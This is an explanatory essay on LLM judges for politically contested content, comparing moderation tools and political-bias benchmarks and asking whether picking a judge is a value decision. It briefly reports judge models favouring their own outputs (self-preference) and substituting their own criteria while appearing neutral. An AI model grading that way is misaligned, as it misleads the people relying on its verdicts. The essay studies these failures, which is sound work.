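# Language models as judges of politically contested content: is choosing the judge a value decision?

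## What an LLM judge does and how two judges are compared

An LLM judge is a large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) instructed to score, classify or rank texts. Researchers and AI companies use them to grade other models for political bias. Platforms use them to apply speech rules to posts, and fact-checking systems use them to rate the truth of political claims.

Two judges can give the same sentence very different scores. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million hateful, neutral and friendly template sentences. The friendly ones followed patterns like "All X are great people". When X was "alt-right members", supporters of an American far-right movement, the moderation tool of the French company Mistral gave the sentences an average hate score of 0.957 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them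 0.000. The sentences were artificial and the systems date from 2024, so the gap is poor evidence of what any platform would remove today. Still, neither score is obviously a malfunction, because praise for a far-right movement could be a warning sign or just a kind remark about some people.

A platform that uses one of these judges would probably hide the sentence, and a platform that uses the other would leave it up. Is choosing between them a technical decision that an accuracy check can settle, or a value decision that commits the person choosing to a view about whose interests, or which mistakes, matter more?

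### From text to verdict

The operator of a judge decides what the model will see and what form its answer will take. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, sort judges by whether they receive one text, two, or a longer list at once. The judge returns a score for each text, a ranking, or a pick of the best. Moderation usually works on one post at a time. Tests for political bias often use pairs, because a lukewarm essay against a carbon tax suggests bias only when compared with a rousing one in favour of it.

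The judge's prompt contains the text and a rubric, which gives the instructions and criteria for the verdict. On a platform, the rubric is the speech policy. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) had four models rate articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. Its rubric defines a neutral text by eight conditions, such as presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, separating fact from opinion, and avoiding judgemental language. The judge must choose one of five labels, from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", and justify the choice in at most 300 characters. The study then converts the labels to numbers from −2 to +2.

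Vlahos and colleagues also deleted the definition and reran 100 pairs of articles, and about 86% of the labels stayed the same. They take this as reassurance that their results do not depend on the wording, which seems right. But it also means that most of the standard the models applied came from the models themselves, or from the one-line descriptions of the labels, which stayed in the prompt.

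*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used the paired format, with a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published test of political bias. In the study, 11 models wrote passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. The judge sees a request to support, say, environmental policies, a matching request to oppose them, and the two responses. It answers A if the model helped the supporter more, B if it helped the opponent more, and C if it treated them alike. The test measures even-handedness, meaning that a model gives requests from opposing political sides help of similar depth and quality.

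An operator flags, hides or removes a text only when its score crosses a threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of scores and flags that Mistral's moderation tool flags a sentence above 0.629 and OpenAI's above 0.40. If a post scored 0.5 on both, OpenAI's tool would flag it as hate speech and Mistral's would not. Google's Perspective API returns only a score, so the platform has to set the threshold itself.

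General-purpose models have no published threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes asked them for both a score and a yes-or-no answer and estimated the score at which the answer became "yes". That score varied with the group the sentence targeted. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians or "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for sentences with anti-Black slurs. A fixed threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either, because a tool can score the same insult higher when it targets one group rather than another.

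Judging contested content is more than an engineering problem. Content is contested when informed people disagree about it because of their political or moral values, and not only because they lack facts. For example, how many people a country deported last year is a factual question, even if the figure is hard to find, but whether an article about the deportations is "biased" usually depends at least partly on values. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two problems with rubric terms. A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is vague when one meaning has no clear boundary, so that even after a policy specifies emotional harm, nobody can say exactly how much distress is enough. A longer rubric can remove ambiguity but tends to leave some vagueness, and the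 judge must still label the borderline cases.

### Strictness, leaning and rubric reading

When two judges disagree about contested content, the cause may be strictness, leaning or rubric reading.

Strictness is how readily a judge finds a fault, whichever side the text favours. Suppose two judges check 100 opinion pieces for bias, 50 in favour of more immigration and 50 against. One flags 30 pieces on each side and the other flags 5 on each side. The first judge is much stricter, but neither favours a side.

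Leaning is a judge's tendency to treat matched texts differently according to the political or moral side they favour. A judge that flags "Gun owners don't care whether children die" but passes "Gun-control activists don't care whether children die" has a leaning, at least on this pair.

Rubric reading is how a judge interprets criteria that can be understood in more than one way. Take the rule "no attacks on people for their religion" and the post "Catholicism is a fraud." One judge removes the post because it counts an attack on a faith as an attack on its followers, while another leaves it up because it names no people. Each judge might make the same decision if the post were about Islam or atheism instead.

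These causes are hard to tell apart in real data because any of them can make one judge flag more content than another. In the encyclopedia study, DeepSeek's model labelled 86.9% of articles neutral, while Claude labelled only 25% neutral. Vlahos and colleagues attribute this gap to a difference in strictness, which is reasonable because the judges rarely rated the same article in opposite directions.

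The best evidence on how judges read rubrics comes from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five open models 56 rules, paraphrased from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, and asked whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with them. On 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

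To see how each judge read the rules, He and colleagues told it to read them broadly, by their purpose, and then narrowly, by their text. Where the two readings gave different verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the judge had given without guidance. All five models favored broad readings overall, but to different degrees, and on some rules most of them favored narrow ones. On the five most disputed rules, telling the judges to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement, although some methods had little effect on some rules. A judge that reads a prohibition broadly will also flag more texts, so a difference in interpretation can easily be mistaken for a difference in strictness.

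Something like this seems to have happened in *Clash of Languages*. Before the main study, Amayuelas and colleagues tried out three judges on the same 2,419 pairs. Google's Gemini-3-Flash graded 85.9% of them even-handed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded 97.2%. The researchers then checked 12 of the disputed pairs against the rubric by hand. Typically, a model asked to argue against something had listed the arguments only to rebut each one, or had written a balanced overview instead. Gemini counted this as declining the request, while GPT-5.4-mini counted it as help because both responses contained substantive text. The researchers sided with Gemini in 11 of the 12 cases and concluded that the judges differed in how they interpreted the rubric, although from the rates alone Gemini just looks stricter.

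Twelve cases is a small sample when the main pattern of disagreement covers 258 pairs, and the people who checked them were not independent graders. The prompt also leaves some room for the laxer reading, because it tells the judge to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the three possible answers mention only whether the model helped or declined. I still find the explanation plausible.

 

The judges' different readings of "help" also split them the same way in all 258 pairs: Gemini found that the model had served the supporter better than the opponent, and GPT-5.4-mini found no difference. "Supporter" here means someone who favours a position, whatever their party, and the positions range from environmental policies to national identity. But the laxer reading is worse for a user who asked for the case against a policy and got a half-hearted essay than for one who asked for the case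 in favour. A judge with no leaning of its own can therefore disadvantage one side through how it reads the word "help".

Judges also react to things that have nothing to do with politics. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that formatting strongly swayed most of the five judges it tested, that length affected different models in different directions, and that the order of the answers hardly mattered. Newer models still show such effects. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge of 2026 changed about 10 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, averaged over twelve bias tests.

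### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two judges is percent agreement, the share of texts on which they return the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Here is an invented example in which two judges grade 100 pairs of responses.

| | Judge B: even-handed | Judge B: not even-handed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: even-handed | 91 | 4 | 95 |
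| Judge A: not even-handed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judges agree on 92 of 100 pairs, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement because each judge gives the verdict "even-handed" 95% of the time. If they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would give "even-handed" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs and both would give "not" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement and asks how much of the remaining room the judges have filled:

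κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It is low because the judges agreed on only one of the nine pairs in which at least one of them found a fault. An operator could not tell from the 92% agreement or the matching totals that replacing judge A with judge B would change four of the five flagged texts.

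Amayuelas and colleagues report a kappa of 0.28 for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. Given the judges' flag rates of 14.1% and 2.8%, that implies the same verdict on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 84% expected by chance. Kappa is low here because Gemini flagged far more pairs than GPT-5.4-mini, which is not why it was low in the invented table. With these rates, kappa could not have gone above about 0.30 even if Gemini had flagged every pair that GPT-5.4-mini flagged. The reported value is close to that maximum because nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's flags were on pairs that Gemini also flagged. A low kappa can mean that judges flag different texts or that one flags far more than the other, and the full table is needed to tell which.

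Kappa is also unstable when faults are rare. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains language models on Polish texts from before 1918, used five judges to look for prejudice in what its models wrote. A human annotator also read 27 of the items and found prejudice in three. Kappa between the human and the judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.47, and changing the verdict on one item moved it by more than 0.1. Differences between kappas based on so few positive cases mean very little.

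For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. It does not show whether one judge is stricter than the other by a constant amount. If one judge gives three texts 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 although the judges never agree. A negative correlation can reveal that a judge has read the scale backwards. Amayuelas and colleagues also had their judges rate refusals from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (unhelpful refusal). Scores from Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.73, while those from the third candidate, Cohere's Command A, correlated negatively with both. The researchers concluded that Command A was reading the scale in reverse.

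Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of judges. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be calculated even when some verdicts are missing. On ordered scales, it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. For the invented table, alpha is also 0.16. In the encyclopedia study, the four judges gave identical labels to only 24% of articles, but their labels were within one step of each other on 88%, and alpha was 0.40.

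None of these statistics measures whether the judges are right. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of the political values that models express in role-play, used three judges chosen for their different politics: a Grok model as the rightmost, a GPT model as the leftmost and a Claude model near the centre. Their kappas were between 0.84 and 0.91, so models with different political positions can grade almost alike. Yet the judges did not place a deliberately balanced control answer at the centre of the scale, which suggests that judges who agree closely may still share an error.

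### When the choice is a value decision

A value decision is one that facts and accuracy alone cannot justify, because it ranks interests, errors or principles. Setting a moderation threshold is a fairly clear case. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 will catch more hate speech and hide more innocent posts. Testing can show how many more of each, given an agreed definition of hate speech, but people must still decide how many wrongly hidden posts to accept for each additional hateful post removed.

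Whether choosing a judge is a value decision is a separate question from whether the choice has political effects. Suppose a fact-checking judge keeps misreading crime tables and marks the opposition's correct figures as false. Replacing it will help the opposition, perhaps a lot, but the operator can defend the change on accuracy alone. Now suppose a gardening forum adopts a judge that treats "Catholicism is a fraud" as an attack on Catholics. The forum has ranked the protection of believers above the freedom to criticise religion, even if nobody there ever mentions religion and the choice has no political effect.

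When Amayuelas and colleagues chose Gemini as their judge, they rejected Command A partly because it read the refusal scale backwards and partly because it showed self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It graded its own responses as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Almost anyone would consider both of these technical defects. They rejected GPT-5.4-mini because it missed failures that the rubric was meant to catch. That is also a technical defect if the rubric establishes that listing a side's arguments and rebutting each one counts as declining to help. If the rubric leaves that question open, the choice of Gemini settled it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for this danger, in which the model's own criterion replaces the user's but the verdict still looks like a neutral application of the rule.

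## The view that choosing a judge is a technical decision

At an exam board, a committee decides what a good history essay must contain, and the board then hires markers who can apply the committee's mark scheme accurately. People may argue for years over the mark scheme, but hardly anyone thinks that hiring the more careful of two markers means taking a side in a historical debate.

On the technical view, an LLM judge applies a rubric that other people wrote, as an exam marker does. The rubric's writers decide what counts as bias or hate speech, in ordinary language that critics can read and challenge. The operator then only has to find out which model applies the rubric most reliably. To do this, the operator can compare a model's verdicts with those of careful human readers, run the same texts again, swap the names of the parties or add a second model.

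On this view, a model with political leanings can still be a good judge. It may express left-leaning opinions on abortion and still recognise which of two essays has more evidence. If its politics do distort its verdicts, it will treat otherwise matched texts differently depending on their politics, and the operator can measure that like any other error. *PoliticsBench* gives this view some support, because its judges agreed closely despite their political differences.

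Defenders of this view usually blame the rubric when two good judges disagree. If a rule against attacks on people for their religion does not settle how to treat "Catholicism is a fraud", they say the platform should rewrite the rule, because choosing a model that reads it the way the platform prefers would hide the decision. The best reason to hold the view is probably that an operator who has to defend its choice with error rates gives outsiders something to check. If operators may choose a judge for its values, they can choose one for its politics, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

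### How two laboratories grade political bias

AI laboratories and benchmark authors act on this view more than they argue for it. The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, picks even-handedness as its standard, and uses a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the grading.

The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing sides, for instance with Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Nine task types cover requests such as persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on three criteria:

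- Even-handedness: whether one side gets better help, such as three detailed paragraphs when the other gets a few bullet points.
- Opposing perspectives: whether a response acknowledges counterarguments, through caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

Anthropic's code repository, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, shows how these judgements become percentages. For even-handedness, the grader answers A, B or C, as in *Clash of Languages*, with C for responses that are "similarly helpful". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and Anthropic counts the pair as even-handed if the probability of "C" is above 0.5. For the other two criteria, which have five-point scales, Anthropic adds the probabilities of the ratings 4 and 5 for each response, averages the two sums, and applies the same threshold.

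Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often (46%), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). Llama 4 refused most often (9%), followed by Opus 4.1 (5%) and Sonnet 4.5 (3%), while Grok 4 almost never refused. The conditions were not quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation, but ran Gemini and GPT-5 without any. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be balanced on political topics, which may explain some of its lead over GPT-5.

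A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test with a different idea of bias. It has about 500 prompts: 100 topics, each with five questions that run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each response from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
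- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, which had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most.

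To check the grader, OpenAI wrote reference responses that illustrate the standards in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Even these responses do not score zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, which is plausible. If so, comparing a model's score with those of the reference responses is more informative than comparing it with zero.

The two tests can disagree about the same response. A rousing one-sided essay passes Anthropic's test if the other side gets an equally rousing one, whereas OpenAI's grader looks at each response separately and could mark down one that amplifies the user's slant. A defender of the technical view would consider this disagreement appropriate, because the companies have made different value decisions and published both, and a reader can prefer one definition without knowing anything about the graders.

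### Replacing the grader

If the judge is only an instrument, replacing it with another good one should change the results little. Anthropic tested this with 250 of its prompts, using Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as alternative graders of each model's responses. The table compares each alternative with Sonnet 4.5. The correlations are between the overall scores the graders gave the models.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
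|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Correlation, even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that its results do not depend strongly on the grader.

That is a little too generous. Most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance, as in the invented kappa example. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement implies that chance would produce about 82% agreement. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem if each rests on six points, one per model, as the description suggests. With six points, a correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.98. One model scoring far below the rest, as Llama 4 did, can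 also produce a high correlation even if the graders disagree about the order of the other five.

Llama 4 was also the model on which the graders differed most. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a manual check of the discrepancies found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one response only remarked that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. GPT-5 also passed pairs in which both sides got useful answers but one answer was clearly better argued. Claude rated both kinds of pair as not even-handed. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the graders weight parts of the rubric, with Claude putting more emphasis on comparable substance and presentation.

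The judges read the rubric differently, much as Amayuelas and colleagues later found when they reused it with other judges. The first kind of pair looks like a mistake by GPT-5, since a response that avoids the task is hardly as helpful as one that does it. The second kind is harder to settle, because the rubric includes evidence and persuasiveness in the comparison but doesn't define how large a gap still counts as "similarly helpful". On the technical view, Anthropic could add a sentence defining that gap. Without one, Llama 4's 66% partly reflects how large a gap Claude accepts.

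The two graders also differed in strictness. GPT-5's probabilities were not available, only the answers it picked, so Anthropic looked for the probability thresholds at which Claude's verdicts best matched GPT-5's. A threshold of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered it to 0.1, so that a response counted as heavily hedged if Claude gave a high rating at least a 10% probability. GPT-5 must therefore have found heavy hedging more readily than Claude did at 0.5. The adjustment is a sensible way to test whether two graders pick out the same responses, but it cannot show which grader is right about how much hedging counts as heavy. The published figures of 46% and 35% for the Claude models use the 0.5 threshold.

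Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, checked their judge more thoroughly. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, then swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same. Seven open models classified the violation, rated its severity, defended the aggressor and defended the target. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, compared the two responses in each of 5,600 pairs and scored their disparity from 0 to 15 by adding up five kinds of difference, such as loaded wording and uneven legal standards. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial ones.

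The researchers then had GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, grade all the pairs again. Its grades were much harsher, by 1.52 to 2.17 points depending on the model being graded, but it ranked the seven models almost identically. Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, giving a rank correlation of 0.93. The two judges' grades also led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

Abboud and colleagues tested the judges for leaning by hiding the country names in a subset of pairs. Claude's agreement with its original scores was 0.97 with the names hidden and 0.99 in an ordinary rerun, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that Claude was not scoring responses leniently because they favoured a particular country.

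So the choice of judge had little effect on how the models ranked for even-handedness, but a large effect on their scores. Claude's scores for the seven models on the contested countries ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, a spread about as wide as the gap between the judges. If a government bought only models that scored below 4, at least one would qualify with Claude as the judge, but none would with GLM-4.7, because even the best model's score would rise to at least 4.39.

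Abboud and colleagues advise readers to rely on comparisons between models and conditions rather than on individual verdicts. A benchmark can follow that advice because it averages over hundreds of pairs, but a platform deciding whether to remove one person's post has to rely on an individual verdict.

### Companies that grade their own models

Claude graded Claude in Anthropic's test, and GPT-5 thinking graded itself and related models in OpenAI's. Self-preference is a documented fault in LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's guidance on auditing these judges, which warns that they may overrate responses from their own model family.

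Some evidence counts against the charge that Anthropic's grader favored Claude. The grader placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models, which a grossly biased grader would not have done, although a grader can inflate the scores of related models and still rank a rival first. The check with GPT-5 is better evidence, because the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4, not Claude. Anthropic also published the prompts and the rubric, so a competitor can repeat the test with its own grader. OpenAI reports no comparison with another company's grader, and it used its own reference responses for validation.

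A subtler version of the objection remains after these replies. A model trained towards a standard will tend to score well with a grader that interprets the rubric by the same standard, even if the grader doesn't know whose text it is reading. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and as a grader Claude put more weight than GPT-5 on comparable substance and presentation. This tendency is harmless when a company wants to know whether its model meets its own goals, but it matters more in a public ranking of competitors who may have trained their models towards a different standard.

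The more recent scores are harder to assess. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It links to the published method but doesn't name the grader for the new runs. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's October post, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), gives a score of 99% to each of the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The site checked five Anthropic pages and found no grader, number of pairs or margin of error for that result.

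The rise from about 95% to 99% could mean that the models improved, that a newer Claude did the grading and was more lenient, or both. By the standards of the technical view, this ambiguity is a reporting fault that Anthropic could easily fix by naming the grader and having it regrade a sample of the 2025 responses.

The site also ran a small test with judges from outside Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated both even-handed on 35. These results make blatant favouritism in Anthropic's figure less likely. But with 36 pairs, the confidence intervals run from 82% to 100%, so the test is too small to distinguish a model that is even-handed 99% of the time from one that is even-handed 90% of the time. Its design also differs from Anthropic's.

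A benchmark author can avoid the problem more easily than a company can. Abboud and colleagues used Claude as their main judge and tested no Anthropic models. Another option is to ask users how slanted they find the answers, as Andy Hall and colleagues did in work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

### Agreement and correctness

An outside grader does not help much if all graders make the same mistakes. Language models learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so their errors may well coincide. Suppose two judges label each pair either "even-handed" or "not even-handed", and each is wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of pairs. If they make the same errors, they will agree on every pair and still be wrong on 10%.

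This makes Anthropic's comparison with people ambiguous. Models agreed with one another more often than humans did, perhaps because they apply a rubric more carefully or because they resemble one another more than people do. Comparing the models' verdicts with the humans' would help to separate these explanations, but the 85% figure measures only agreement among the human graders.

*Poli-Bias* compares its judges with two people, who graded 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The two people's agreement with each other, measured by a kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.75. Claude's agreement with them was 0.50, and GLM-4.7's was 0.33. Abboud and colleagues had filled half the sample with the pairs on which disagreement was greatest. On the other half, chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 for the two people, 0.69 for Claude and 0.66 for GLM-4.7. The judges therefore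 agree with people fairly well on ordinary pairs and much less on difficult ones, although 25 random pairs is a small sample.

Google's advice from October 2026, as Lagonsin reports it, addresses these worries with a three-part audit. First, a team should give the judge the same text several times. Large swings in the scores suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. Second, the team should compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate whenever most of the texts are fine. Third, the team should use several judges. Separate evaluators can each score one criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the score for factual accuracy, and at least two different models can grade the same output to show where they disagree.

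Google acknowledges that LLM judges "are not objective arbiters of truth", but its remedy is still an engineering one, and a team could carry out most of it in a few days. *Build an expert judge*, from Chrome for Developers, sets a target kappa of at least 0.61. Claude meets this target on the random half of the *Poli-Bias* sample but misses it on the whole sample. A single cut-off is crude, though, because kappa also depends on how rare faults are.

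The first part of the audit cannot detect a judge that always interprets "help" in the same debatable way, because such a judge gives stable scores. A second model may expose the ambiguity, as GPT-5 did for Llama 4, but only if it happens to interpret the word differently.

The second part depends on who the experts are. For a rule against posting home addresses, almost any careful reader will do. For two essays on abortion, the operator could recruit political scientists, campaigners from both sides or a cross-section of voters, and these groups may not agree on which pairs are "similarly helpful". One judge might then match the campaigners best and another the political scientists, and error rates could not show which judge to use until someone decided whose verdicts count as correct. A defender of the technical view can reply that this decision belongs in the rubric, where the operator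 should publish it. That position is consistent, but it requires more than Anthropic or OpenAI has done, since a published rubric alone does not identify whose reading of it is correct.

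## The view that choosing a judge is a choice of values

An error rate counts hiding a harmless joke and leaving up a threat as one mistake each, and it depends on a list of correct verdicts that somebody had to approve. People who consider the choice of a judge a value decision conclude that an accuracy check cannot settle it. Their view does not require the judge to have a political leaning, although many models have one. It rests on three independent arguments, which concern the harm that different mistakes cause, the vague words in rubrics, and the way operators test candidate judges against human raters.

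### The cost of each kind of mistake

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their work, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis and they must decide when it is strong enough. They should demand a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the buckles would hurt hardly anyone. The same probability of being right could therefore be high enough for the buckles but too low for the drug. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

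For content moderation, the argument looks like this:

1. A judge that labels a post a breach of the rules accepts a hypothesis that may be false.
2. How much evidence the label should require depends on how bad it is to remove an innocent post and how bad it is to leave up a harmful one.
3. Facts about the post cannot settle how bad each mistake is.
4. Judges differ in how much evidence they require, so choosing one of them is a value decision.

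A little arithmetic makes the second premise precise. Let p be the probability that a post breaches the rule, C1 the cost of wrongful removal, and C2 the cost of wrongful retention, when a post that breaches the rule stays up. Removal is a mistake only if the post is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it does breach the rule, so the expected cost is p × C2. Removal is the better option when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

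Remove the post if p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

A platform that considers wrongful retention three times as bad as wrongful removal should remove posts whose probability of breaching the rules is above 0.25. If a second platform considers wrongful removal three times as bad as wrongful retention, its threshold is 0.75. The first would remove a post with a probability of 0.5 and the second would keep it, even if they agree on every fact about it. Only the relative badness of the two mistakes matters, so a platform doesn't need to put an absolute value on free speech, but it does need to decide how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed breach. The formula also assumes that all mistakes of one kind are equally bad, which is unrealistic because hiding a candidate's post the day before an election is worse than hiding a trivial one.

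*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of posts that mix languages, explicitly treats missing a hateful post as a more serious error than flagging a harmless one. Its moderation system may therefore let through at most 5% of hateful posts but flag up to 10% of harmless ones. Within those limits, the researchers choose the thresholds that send the fewest posts to human reviewers. The number of wrongful flags the limits allow for each missed post depends on how many posts are hateful. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, the limits allow 5 missed posts and 90 wrongful flags, or 18 flags per missed post. If 500 are hateful, they allow 25 missed posts and 50 wrongful flags, or 2 flags per missed post.

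Now imagine two judges that each grade the same 1,000 posts with 90% accuracy:

| | Wrongful removals | Missed breaches | Total cost if a miss is three times as bad | Total cost if a wrongful removal is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 80 | 20 | 140 | 260 |
| Lenient judge | 20 | 80 | 260 | 140 |

Accuracy cannot rank these two judges, and in other cases it can rank the less suitable judge higher. If the lenient judge's developer cut its misses from 80 to 60, its accuracy would rise to 92%, but a platform mainly concerned about missed breaches should still prefer the strict judge, whose weighted errors total 140, against 200 for the lenient judge. This argument requires only that the judges differ in strictness, so it holds even when neither favours a political side. For the same reason, it does not show that an operator who picks the strict judge has taken a political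 position.

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended his argument to earlier steps, including how scientists describe their data. She used the example of a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree, so they decided by majority vote. Their count made dioxin look safer, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules. Pathologists put the public at risk if they call every borderline growth harmless, but may burden industry needlessly if they call every one cancerous.

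A model handles borderline data in much the same way when it classifies "someone should deal with this senator" as a threat or a complaint. The operator sees only the score the model then produces.

Douglas also considers whether hiding the dose from the pathologists would have solved the problem. If their mistakes fell evenly on dosed and undosed rats, they would largely cancel out in the comparison. But livers from the two highest doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers. An operator who hides party names from a judge could face a similar problem. If most of the borderline posts come from one party's supporters, a judge that removes every borderline post will affect that party more, even though it treats matched posts identically and so has no leaning.

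On Douglas's account, values help decide which mistake to risk, but they are never evidence that a claim is true. An operator may therefore choose a stricter judge because missing a threat is worse than wrongly hiding a joke. The account does not justify choosing a judge because it finds more faults in the opposition's posts. This distinction partly answers supporters of the technical view, who worry that operators allowed to choose a judge based on values will choose based on politics. But an operator can still give the first reason while acting on the second, and outsiders can check this only if the operator has published how it weighs the two mistakes.

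### Leaving the threshold to the operator

The best-known reply to Rudner is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for both uses will get it wrong for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet apply their own standards.

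For an LLM judge, this means the model supplies the probability of a breach and the operator sets the threshold. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, divide the work this way and call the threshold "a policy determination". The strict judge and the lenient judge in the table could even be one model with two thresholds. In that case, only setting the threshold involves deciding which mistakes are worse, and choosing the model is a technical matter.

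This is a good reply, but it works only if the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the posts it scores at 0.25 really do breach the rule. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), a study of power grids, shows that thresholds based on the costs of mistakes reduced the risk when the scores were calibrated, but that the risk stayed high when they weren't, especially if one mistake cost much more than the other. Power grids have little in common with political posts, but the formula takes p as given in both cases, so a wrong p produces wrong removals. A defender of the technical view can fairly say that calibration is an engineering problem and that operators should test for it.

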